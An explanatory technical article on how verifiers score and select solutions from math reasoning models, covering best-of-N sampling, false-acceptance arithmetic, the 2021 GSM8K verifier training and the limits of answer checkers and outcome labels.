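# Training verifiers to select correct solutions for reasoning models trained on synthetic data

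## What a verifier does and where it sits in training and use

A verifier is a model that scores a proposed solution for correctness without access to the right answer. Researchers pair verifiers with language models that solve problems in mathematics, science and programming by writing out their reasoning. Such a model produces a different solution each time it runs on the same problem, and often some are right and others wrong. Developers use the verifier's scores to choose which machine-written solutions a model should learn from and which of several solutions to show a user.

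In one short math problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the question is how much Jeff gets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) prints several solutions to it that versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote. One calls Brad's money x and Jeff's 4x, so 5x = 100, x = 20, and Jeff gets 80 dollars. Another starts by giving Brad the whole 100 dollars and concludes that Jeff gets 4 × 100 = 400. The model that writes the solutions is the generator, and each solution it writes for a given problem is a candidate. The known correct final answer, here 80, is the reference answer.

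An answer checker is a program or model that compares a candidate's final answer with the reference answer or runs tests on its code. It can reject 400 by comparing it with 80, which takes a few lines of code and doesn't require understanding the problem. A verifier has to judge a solution without the reference answer, for example by noticing that nobody can get 400 dollars out of 100. Cobbe and colleagues tried verifiers of two sizes, and the smaller one mistakenly ranked the 400-dollar solution first among 100 candidates. A wrong solution that a verifier passes or scores highly is called a false acceptance.

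Papers use the word "verifier" loosely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) apply it to programs that match final answers, test suites that run code, and language models that judge a response against a reference. The system in *AutoVerifier* (2026) takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate as input. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) prompts a language model to compare only the final answer with the reference, regardless of the reasoning. All of these are answer checkers, because each needs a reference answer or a set of tests.

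Answer checkers make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. Checkers rarely accept a wrong final answer in mathematics, but they don't check the reasoning, and they can't grade a problem that has no reference answer.

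### Before training and at use

Synthetic data are training problems or solutions that a model has written. Developers usually make synthetic solutions by rejection sampling, in which they sample many candidates for each problem, keep only those that pass a check, and train a model on them. If every problem comes with a reference answer, an answer checker can do the filtering. A verifier is useful when there is no reference answer, perhaps because a model wrote the problems too, or when the developer also wants to discard solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The model is trained to imitate every solution that passes, so a false acceptance adds an error to its training data.

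The verifier can also be used after training. The generator produces N candidate solutions to a new problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, leaves the generator unchanged and requires only extra computation.

Best-of-N can return a correct solution only if the generator wrote one, so its accuracy is at most pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. (Cobbe and colleagues call this test@N, and other papers call it coverage.) The natural alternative to best-of-N is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most frequent final answer and needs no verifier. If five candidates for Jeff's problem end in 80, 400, 80, 100 and 80, majority voting returns 80.

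The gap between pass@N and majority-vote accuracy is the most a verifier can gain over majority voting, and it can be large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the two for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. With enough samples, pass@N reached 98%, while majority voting stayed near 43%. So on more than half of the problems, at least one sample was correct but majority voting selected a wrong answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) explains that when correct solutions are rare, finding a few more of them does not change which answer is most common. A good verifier could in principle select a correct solution that appears only once in a thousand samples.

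Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use "rejection sampling" for a procedure during use rather than training, in which the generator keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one. The arithmetic is the same as for filtering training data, so their results are relevant to both.

### The assumption that judging is easier than solving

Using a verifier assumes that judging a solution is easier than writing one. If both were equally hard, there would be little reason to expect the verifier's verdicts to add anything. Cobbe and colleagues called verification "a simpler task than generation in general". In its public announcement of the same work, OpenAI wrote "often" instead of "in general". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the advantage of judging over solving as a recurring finding in a large literature and as the basis of best-of-N.

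For some tasks, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. But he also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, the generator needs to find only one of them, while a verifier must also judge borderline cases correctly. Wei observes that an answer key makes any competition problem trivial to check, but a verifier has to work without one.

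Some worked solutions to mathematics problems are quick to check. Jeff's 80 dollars is one example, since 80 and 20 make 100 and 80 is four times 20, but harder problems seldom offer such a shortcut. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 general-purpose models judge one another's solutions and found that the judges tended to work out their own solution and compare. On hard problems, the judge's own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution. A verifier that works this way is solving the problem a second time, which reduces the supposed advantage of checking over solving.

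The most direct test of whether verifying is easier than solving is *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025). They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, written by three leading models of 2025, and mathematically trained annotators marked all 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and Pandit and colleagues read this as a sign that verifying is easier.

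Beating the solver's score is a less demanding standard than it looks, though. A judge that marks every step "correct" agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are correct, so its score equals the solver's. To score higher, a judge only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones, which is useful but far from reliable. Many of the other models in the study barely managed this, and the weaker ones accepted almost every step, right or wrong.

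### The correct share of accepted solutions

How much good a verifier does depends on the solutions it has to judge as well as on the verifier. Let p be the generator's accuracy on a problem, meaning the chance that any one candidate is correct. Let a be the rate at which the verifier accepts correct candidates, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, the rate of false acceptance. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability p·a. It is both wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)·b. Those are the only two ways to be accepted, so the correct share of accepted solutions is

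p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·b)

This is Bayes' rule, and versions of it appear throughout the literature. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) builds a model from the same components, with easy and hard tasks and a verifier whose error rates are the same on both.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1). It checks 1,000 candidates for each of two problems, one that the generator gets right 30% of the time and one that the generator gets right 5% of the time.

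| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 300 | 50 |
| Correct and accepted | 270 | 45 |
| Wrong and accepted | 70 | 95 |
| Correct share of accepted | 79% | 32% |

The verifier is the same in both columns, but the harder problem has many more wrong solutions for it to accept by mistake, so two thirds of the solutions it accepts are wrong. Filtering synthetic data with this verifier therefore gives a fairly clean set of solutions to problems the generator already solves some of the time, but a mostly wrong set for the problems the generator most needs to learn.

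Lu and colleagues call the difference between this share and p the verifier gain, which comes to 49 points in the first column and 27 in the second. They tested it on 144 pairings of a generator with a verifier, letting the generator try up to ten times for an accepted solution. The formula's prediction followed the measured improvement closely, and more closely at ten attempts than at three. (Their verifiers, like those of Zhou and of Pandit, were mostly ordinary language models with a prompt asking for a verdict, without special training for the job.)

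Sampling more candidates does not solve the problem. Iyengar proves that if a system picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of returning a correct one rises with N but cannot exceed the share in the formula. At p = 0.05, at least one of 100 candidates is correct more than 99% of the time (pass@100), but the system returns a correct one only 32% of the time. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate instead, which can do better or worse than a random pick. Its accuracy depends on how many of the very highest-scoring candidates are correct. A verifier that is sound on average may be poor at the top of its score range, where overoptimisation begins.

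On hard problems, b matters far more than a. Raising a from 0.9 to 1 lifts the share at p = 0.05 only from 32% to 34%. To get back to 79%, b would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2%. Verifiers' mistakes are not independent, so requiring two verifiers to agree helps less than multiplying their rates would suggest. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a 500-problem subset of MATH were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If the mistakes were independent, requiring agreement would lower b to 0.01 and a to 0.81, and the share would rise to 81%.

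The p in the formula also applies to one problem at a time, so using an average can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which is close to the favorable column of the table. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would contain a correct solution 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. For those 44, even the right-hand column overstates the chance of success.

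In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in candidate training solutions. A model wrote up to eight solutions per problem, an answer checker passed or failed them, and three mathematicians with doctorates re-marked a sample of those that passed. The mathematicians rejected 28% of the passed solutions on problems where the first two attempts included both a pass and a failure, 35% where it took three or four attempts to get a pass, and 49% where it took five to eight. With 100 solutions in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be. The filter was an answer checker, not a trained verifier, so the typical fault was a correct final answer with a flawed derivation. Such faults seem to be much rarer on easy problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, graders judged over 90% of the correct-answer solutions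 to grade-school problems to be sound, even on problems the model seldom got right.

The worked cases keep a and b fixed, but both vary in real verifiers. Zhou and colleagues found that a falls as problems get harder, which makes the right-hand column even worse. They found no such pattern in b across problems, but b depends heavily on which model wrote the solution. One of their verifiers, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B (b = 0.32) but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B (b = 0.83), whose errors appear in tidy, consistent arguments. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by a/b. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, that factor would be about 3 for the weak generator and 1.2 for the strong one, so acceptance would give almost no information about whether the strong generator's solution is correct.

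## How the GSM8K verifiers of 2021 were trained

Unlike most of the judges described so far, the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues built in October 2021 were specially trained, using 750,000 solutions that a generator had written and an answer checker had labelled. The method needs problems with reference answers, so the researchers first built a set of them.

### The GSM8K problems

GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, contains about 8,500 word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies per person.

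Contract workers wrote the problems, sometimes starting from a question suggested by GPT-3, and explained the solutions in ordinary sentences instead of bare equations. The researchers measured how similar the problems were and used the results to discourage writers from reusing templates. If the test problems had closely resembled the training problems, a model could have scored well by putting new numbers into a familiar pattern.

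Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or dropped any problem on which the answers disagreed. In a final check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which Cobbe and colleagues took as their estimate of the share with a serious error or ambiguity. Later audits of the test problems found more. *KisMATH* (2025) lists 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of 300, nearly 9%, including one in which ten cow stalls become twenty halfway through. They inspected every question that any of several models got wrong, while the *KisMATH* audit looked for disagreements with a single model, which probably explains part of the difference. A wrong reference answer in the training set would make every correct solution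 to that problem count as wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues first tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the human-written solutions and let each model answer each test problem once. The largest had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Accuracy improved with model size, but only slowly. Extending the trend on a logarithmic scale, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times as many training problems, or 750,000, to reach the same score. They blamed the slow improvement on how language models write. A model produces a solution one token (a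 word or piece of a word) at a time and cannot correct what it has written, so a single wrong step often makes the rest of the solution wrong.

The size estimate assumed that only model size would change, and it was far too high. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a GSM8K score of 88% for a base model with 550 billion parameters and eight worked examples in its prompt. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) measured a score of 97.4% for GPT-5 on 400 of the GSM8K problems.

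### Sampling and labelling solutions

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs, or passes through the data. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and an answer checker labelled each solution correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. The verifier trained for one epoch on these 750,000 labelled solutions. Labels of this kind are called outcome labels, and a verifier trained on them is an outcome verifier, or in many papers an outcome reward model. Nobody had to read the solutions, but the checker labelled those with bad reasoning and a right answer as correct.

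To answer a test problem, the system used best-of-N with 100 new candidates.

The 100 solutions have to differ. Language models pick each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favors the most probable tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it would write the same solution 100 times. Cobbe and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and found that 1.0 worked about as well.

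The researchers trained the generator for only two epochs to keep its solutions varied. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter generator for 100 epochs, its accuracy with a single attempt at temperature 0 kept rising almost throughout, but the share of problems solved by at least one of 100 attempts (pass@100) peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. As the model trained repeatedly on the same 7,500 solutions, it became overconfident and its attempts at a problem grew more alike, so 100 attempts covered fewer of the possible approaches. Longer training would thus have lowered the highest accuracy a verifier could reach by choosing among 100 attempts, and given the verifier less varied examples to learn from. The fine-tuned models in the comparison trained for 20 epochs because longer training suits a model that works without a verifier.

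The generator also had to write out its working before giving an answer. When the researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

The generator used a calculator for arithmetic. The training solutions contained specially marked calculations, such as 4*2=8 in Beth's problem, and when the generator wrote the first half of one, a program filled in the result. The program had some minor bugs, and fixing them later raised accuracy with a verifier by about one percentage point. The calculator prevented many arithmetic errors but not mistakes in choosing what to calculate. Jeff's 400 dollars is one of these mistakes, since 4 × 100 = 400 is correct but is the wrong calculation for the problem.

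### A score at every token

The verifier is itself a language model. In most of the experiments it was the same size as the generator and started as a copy of it. At each position in a text, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one vocabulary entry for the verifier's verdict. If z_t is the logit of that entry after token t of a solution, the verifier bases its score s_t on

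k·z_t + c

where k is a gain that stretches the logit and c is a bias that shifts it. These two numbers are all that the researchers added to the language model. The other logits remain free to predict the next token.

Let y be 1 if the solution's outcome label is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The verifier's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error

(s_t − y)²

averaged over the tokens of the solution. Tokens in the question don't count.

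The target y is the same at every token, so the verifier has to predict the outcome from the first token on. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the labels, so the ideal score after any partial solution is the share of solutions with that beginning that reach the right answer. Suppose 30 of the generator's 100 solutions to a problem are correct. The ideal score at the start is then 0.3. If 60% of the solutions that begin by calling Brad's money x are correct, the score should rise to 0.6 after that beginning. It should fall toward 0 after a step from which the generator rarely recovers. A running prediction like this is called a value function. Cross-entropy, the other common loss, is minimized by the same prediction, which may be why Cobbe and colleagues saw a negligible difference when they tried it.

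Cobbe and colleagues displayed a 175-billion-parameter verifier's scores for five hand-picked solutions. In one correct solution, the scores showed uncertainty at first and more confidence as the working progressed. They attributed the early uncertainty to the large share of wrong solutions in the verifier's training data. The ideal forecast would show the same early uncertainty. In another solution, the score fell when the solution gave total spending as $64 instead of $88 (64 + 16 + 8).

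The verifier also made mistakes. It accepted a solution that subtracted 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of a gold one. It rejected a correct solution to a problem that contained both "4 times" and "4 potatoes", possibly because it confused the two. Both mistakes involve losing track of which number belongs to which object, which a calculator can't prevent.

The verifier also continues to train on the generator's task of predicting the next token in the original human-written solutions, which make up half of its training data. Its total loss is the sum of this language-modelling loss and the verifier loss, with equal weights. There are 100 labelled samples for every human solution, so each human solution is repeated 100 times to keep the mix equal. This much repetition would badly reduce the variety of a generator's samples, but the verifier isn't used to generate solutions.

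### The gain from a verifier

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size solved slightly more test problems than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. OpenAI announced that its system had nearly twice the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3. The system scored 55% on one set of GSM8K problems, and a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same set.

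The small models compare less favorably with the large one when measured by computation instead of parameters. The large model writes one solution per problem, while the small generator writes 100 and the small verifier reads all 100. If the computation needed to read or write a token is proportional to the number of parameters, the small pair does 100 × 6 + 100 × 6 = 1,200 units of work for every 175 by the large model, or about seven times as much. Using the small pair can still be worthwhile, because a small model needs less memory and can write its 100 attempts in parallel.

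The baseline was also limited to one attempt. Majority voting over 100 samples would have been a stronger baseline, so the factor of 30 overstates what the verifier adds to a system that already samples many times. Cobbe and colleagues gained some accuracy by taking a vote among the few top-ranked candidates. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 per problem, then began to fall.

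The verifier improved on fine-tuning only when there were enough training problems. Cobbe and colleagues believe that with small training sets it memorised final answers. All the candidate solutions to a problem share one reference answer, so a verifier can reduce its loss by learning, for example, that the answer to the Jeff and Brad problem is 80. This does not help it judge solutions to new problems. Sampling more solutions to the same problems would not fix this, because a training set of 500 problems might yield 50,000 labelled solutions but would still have only 500 answers to memorise.

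As the training set grew, accuracy with a verifier rose faster than accuracy from fine-tuning, because more problems make memorising harder and general signs of a correct solution more useful. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers overtook fine-tuning with fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones needed, which is a little surprising because a larger model also has more capacity to memorise. A larger model may start with better representations of the text, and so learn useful signs of correctness from fewer problems.

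### Changes to the recipe

Scoring every token seems to have protected the verifier against memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues compared their token-level verifier with a solution-level one, which gives one score after the last token. The solution-level verifier learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, fitting the training problems in ways that did not help on new ones. The token-level verifier was still improving late in training and ended up ahead. The researchers suggest that the extra predictions encourage the model to judge the reasoning throughout the solution. The final answer usually hasn't appeared by the middle of a solution, so remembering it helps little there.

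Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, had a similar effect. It switches off a random part of the network's internal signals at each training step, so that the model can't rely too much on any one of them. GPT-3 had been trained without dropout, so the researchers first trained it further on general text to adapt it to losing 20% of the signals. Solution-level verifiers then improved significantly and came close to the token-level ones, which gained only slightly. Because dropout made up most of the difference, token-level scores probably help by preventing overfitting rather than by letting the verifier locate errors. Dropout improved the fine-tuned models too. The comparison between the small pair and the large model didn't use dropout for either.

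Verifiers did worse when trained without the language-modelling loss, and slightly worse when started from the original GPT-3 instead of the generator. Cobbe and colleagues explain both results by arguing that a verifier that models the generator's text well should be better at telling the generator's good solutions from its bad ones. They also tried learning rates and batch sizes up to ten times larger and smaller, but found no significant improvement.

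### Training one model to generate and rank

Others had fine-tuned models to choose among samples before Cobbe and colleagues, who cite a 2020 storytelling system that learned from people's preferences. A month before their paper, *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to math word problems. Each solution was just a formula, such as 25 * 12 / 20 for the number of workers needed to finish a project in 20 days if 12 workers take 25. A single model proposed ten formulas and then ranked them. On Math23K, a collection of 23,162 Chinese word problems, it reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for the same language model fine-tuned only to write formulas.

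The improvement was larger on longer formulas, rising from 0.6 points for formulas with one operation to 7.9 for three and 17.6 for five, although only 3.4% of the problems had formulas that long. The generator has more chances to make a small mistake in a long formula, and Shen and colleagues argue that training a model only to imitate correct formulas does too little to teach it to detect such mistakes.

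Shen and colleagues found that training the generator and the ranker together gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.2% when they were trained separately. Even without ranking, the jointly trained model scored 83.4%, 2.6 points more than the model trained only to write formulas. So more than half of the total gain came from better formulas, and the rest from choosing among them.

Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier separate so that they could stop training the generator early, though they thought it should be possible to combine the two. Shen and colleagues did combine them, and may have chosen differently because of how they sampled. They took the ten most probable formulas from a systematic search, so their system depended less on the variety of random samples than that of Cobbe and colleagues, which drew 100 solutions in free text.

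*Generate & Rank* also has evidence on where the wrong examples should come from. Shen and colleagues trained their ranker on the generator's own formulas and on altered copies of correct ones, made by, for example, changing a number or swapping the two sides of a subtraction. They labelled every formula by its numerical result and made a new set of examples after each epoch. When they kept the first set throughout, accuracy fell to 83.1%, perhaps because the ranker memorised the examples or because the generator had begun to make different mistakes. When they used formulas picked at random from the training data, accuracy fell to 75.2%, lower than with no ranker. A random formula usually has little to do with the problem, so a ranker can reject it without learning to detect the nearly correct formulas that a generator produces. Cobbe and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing all their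 labelled solutions from the generator.

### Coarse heuristics

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification still worked very well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They inferred that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell good solutions from bad ones, instead of checking them thoroughly.

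The success of small verifiers is the better reason for this suspicion. A 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM8K solves only about a fifth of the problems in one attempt, so a verifier of that size probably can't judge a larger model's solutions by solving each problem again. It could be checking the steps one by one, which may be easier than finding them, or using cues that tend to accompany correct answers. For instance, a solution is more likely to be right if it uses every number in the problem or arrives at an answer of plausible size. Cobbe and colleagues didn't identify any such cue. Outcome labels reward a cue as much as a real check if both predict equally well whether the final answer is correct.

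The finding that a large generator matters more than a large verifier is weaker evidence, because a better generator raises accuracy with any verifier. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, raising the generator's accuracy on a problem from 20% to 35% raises the correct share of accepted solutions from 69% to 83%. To get the same improvement with the weaker generator, the verifier would have to accept only 4.6% of wrong solutions. A large verifier might be more accurate than a small one and still not reduce its errors by that much.

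Some of the solutions that the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked first seem to have been checked only superficially. In one problem, Cindy carries a math book and a science book of 2 pounds each, a French book of 4 pounds, an English book of 3 pounds and a history book twice as heavy as the English one, for a total of 17 pounds. The top-ranked solution left out the math and science books and answered 13. In another problem, Bob can buy 100 books for 500 dollars and divides 27,000 dollars among three schools. The top-ranked solution treated 500 dollars as the price of a single book and gave each school 18 books instead of 1,800. Both solutions have correct arithmetic and orderly sentences, so a verifier would have to compare each solution with the problem to find the mistake.

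These examples can't settle the question, partly because Cobbe and colleagues selected them for variety. The 175-billion-parameter generator and verifier also got both problems wrong, answering 15 pounds and 162 books, so a larger verifier wasn't enough to prevent such mistakes. All 100 candidate solutions may also have been wrong, in which case even a perfect verifier would have picked a wrong one.

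## What the labels teach a verifier

Because Cobbe and colleagues labelled each solution by its final answer alone, their verifiers learned to predict whether an answer checker would pass it. The checker passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning and rejects right answers written in a form it doesn't recognise. More training data labelled this way doesn't fix either error, since a verifier that predicted every label perfectly would repeat the checker's mistakes.

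### Right answers from bad reasoning

An outcome label can mark a solution correct even when its reasoning contains an error. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study in which annotators checked the reasoning behind right answers. In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses every 2 days. A model correctly worked out 6 masks per day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. The outcome label is "correct" because the final answer is right.

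The annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions with correct final answers from a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. For a model trained on its own solutions, filtered only by final answer, the share was 19.8%. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 11.4% falls to 4.8% if both annotators of a solution had to find an error, and rises to 18.0% if one was enough.

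Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided such disagreements by using problems whose reasoning a program can check. The problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school problems about quantities such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. The generator records which other quantities each one depends on, so the program can check that every step uses the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step computes what the question asks for.

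The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid solutions to problems that need up to 15 operations. They then tested a model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. At 15 operations, it answered 98.8% of the problems correctly, and 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. At 20 operations, more than any training problem needed, accuracy was 83.3% and 7.5% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. At 23 operations, the hardest level, those figures were 58.0% and 31.6%.

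Of the 750 solutions in that 31.6%, 366 were garbled or misused their own symbols, and most of these could not be parsed. The other 384, or 16% of all correct answers at this level, were well formed and had correct arithmetic, but did not follow from the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. In the paper's running example, the number of manatees per marsh and the number of salivary glands per manatee are both 21, so a solution can add the wrong one and still get the right total. A verifier can detect such a mistake only by comparing the solution with the problem.

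Right answers are also easier to get by luck in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because every answer is a remainder after division by 23. That leaves only 23 possible answers, and always answering zero scores about 15%. Such luck doesn't fully explain the right answers that come with invalid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, 2,470 solutions had a wrong answer, invalid reasoning or both, and 30% of them still had the right answer, twice the score of always answering zero.

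In a more extreme experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on problems paired with the worked solutions of unrelated problems. These models answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, mostly the short ones, but never wrote a valid solution. Outcome labels would mark every solution with a correct answer as a good example, so a verifier trained on them could learn nothing about valid reasoning.

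Much larger models also reach right answers by bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 mathematics questions. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did so in 12 of 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions on which a weaker model had used flawed reasoning in every correct answer.

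### Choosing training solutions by their reasoning

The problem is worst when a question has few possible answers. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, studied StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, gave the right answer in 59% of its solutions, little better than chance. GPT-4, given the relevant facts for each question, rated the reasoning valid in only 19% of the solutions that had the right answer. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample of 100.

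Kawabata and Sugawara then tested how much this matters to a verifier. They trained verifiers on equally large sets of solutions that differed only in the examples labelled correct. One set used ordinary right-answer solutions, another used right-answer solutions whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved, and a third used wrong solutions with the final answer replaced by the right one. For each test question, a verifier chose among five candidates: one valid solution, two with the right answer but bad reasoning, and two with the wrong answer.

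The verifier trained on doctored solutions picked the valid candidate about as often as chance. The one trained on approved solutions did significantly better than the one trained on ordinary right-answer solutions. As the researchers mixed more approved solutions into the ordinary set, the verifier chose valid reasoning more often but right answers about as often as before, so final-answer accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

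GPT-4 was much stronger than the model that wrote the solutions, so the researchers also tried training the verifier without it. Llama 2 7B compared its own solutions that reached the right answer in a knockout tournament of eight, with five comparisons per match. The winner became the verifier's example of a correct solution. With this training, the verifier chose the valid candidate 39% of the time on StrategyQA, up from 30%. The rate rose from 39% to 53% on school science questions, but only from 36% to 41% on reading questions that involve arithmetic, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. Final-answer accuracy rose by 0.15 to 2.35 points. Larger tournaments made the verifier worse, apparently because Llama tended to pick longer solutions and each extra round strengthened that bias.

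### Right answers that the checker rejects

In mathematics, answer checkers more often make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers that compare answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a set of harder problems. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger generators, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

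Many rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known answers without changing their meaning and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of math-verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, at its default settings. Adding a full stop to an accepted answer could get it rejected. Another checker made the rarer mistake of accepting wrong answers. It tolerated differences of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one if the reference answer was 10,000 or more. The tests do not measure how often models write answers in the forms Xin tested.

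For a verifier, the pattern of false rejections matters more than their number. If a checker rejects 14% of correct solutions at random, every solution's ideal score is multiplied by 0.86, and the ranking of the candidates stays the same. If the checker instead rejects every answer in a certain form, the verifier learns to give that form a low score. It may pass over the only correct candidate for a hard problem because of how its answer is written. Since rule-based checkers reject complicated answers more often, a verifier trained on their labels could learn to give low scores to complicated answers in general.

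A model-based checker uses a language model to compare the two answers and can recognise more forms. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a large collection of exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could check. The share was 45.4% across a mixture of college subjects. They had Alibaba's large open model Qwen2.5-72B judge 160,000 answers against their references, then trained a model a tenth of its size on those judgments. The larger model's judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's, although both models could be wrong where they agree.

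Model-based checkers accept more wrong answers than rule-based ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker had a false-rejection rate of 10.4% and accepted no wrong answers. A language model had a false-rejection rate of 16.2% and a false-acceptance rate of 33.6%. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model only to re-examine answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still right. *TinyV* (2025) also adds a small model to recover correct answers that rule-based checkers reject.

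### Step labels from people

Even a perfect answer checker shows only that a wrong solution contains a mistake somewhere. A process verifier, which many papers call a process reward model, trains on labels for individual steps, so it also learns to locate mistakes. This is most useful on hard problems, where nearly every solution goes wrong and an outcome label of "incorrect" adds little information.

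Uesato and colleagues collected such labels for GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a machine-written solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it was false or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The researchers labelled every step before the marked one correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators agreed too rarely or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

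The process verifier trained on these labels did only slightly better than an outcome verifier. Each verifier chose an answer to each test problem by a vote among 96 candidate solutions, weighted by its scores. The chosen answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with the process verifier, 14.8% with the outcome verifier and 22.3% with majority voting. The outcome verifier was also nearly as good at avoiding bad reasoning. Among the chosen solutions that had the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step with the process verifier, 4.4% with the outcome verifier and 11.4% with majority voting.

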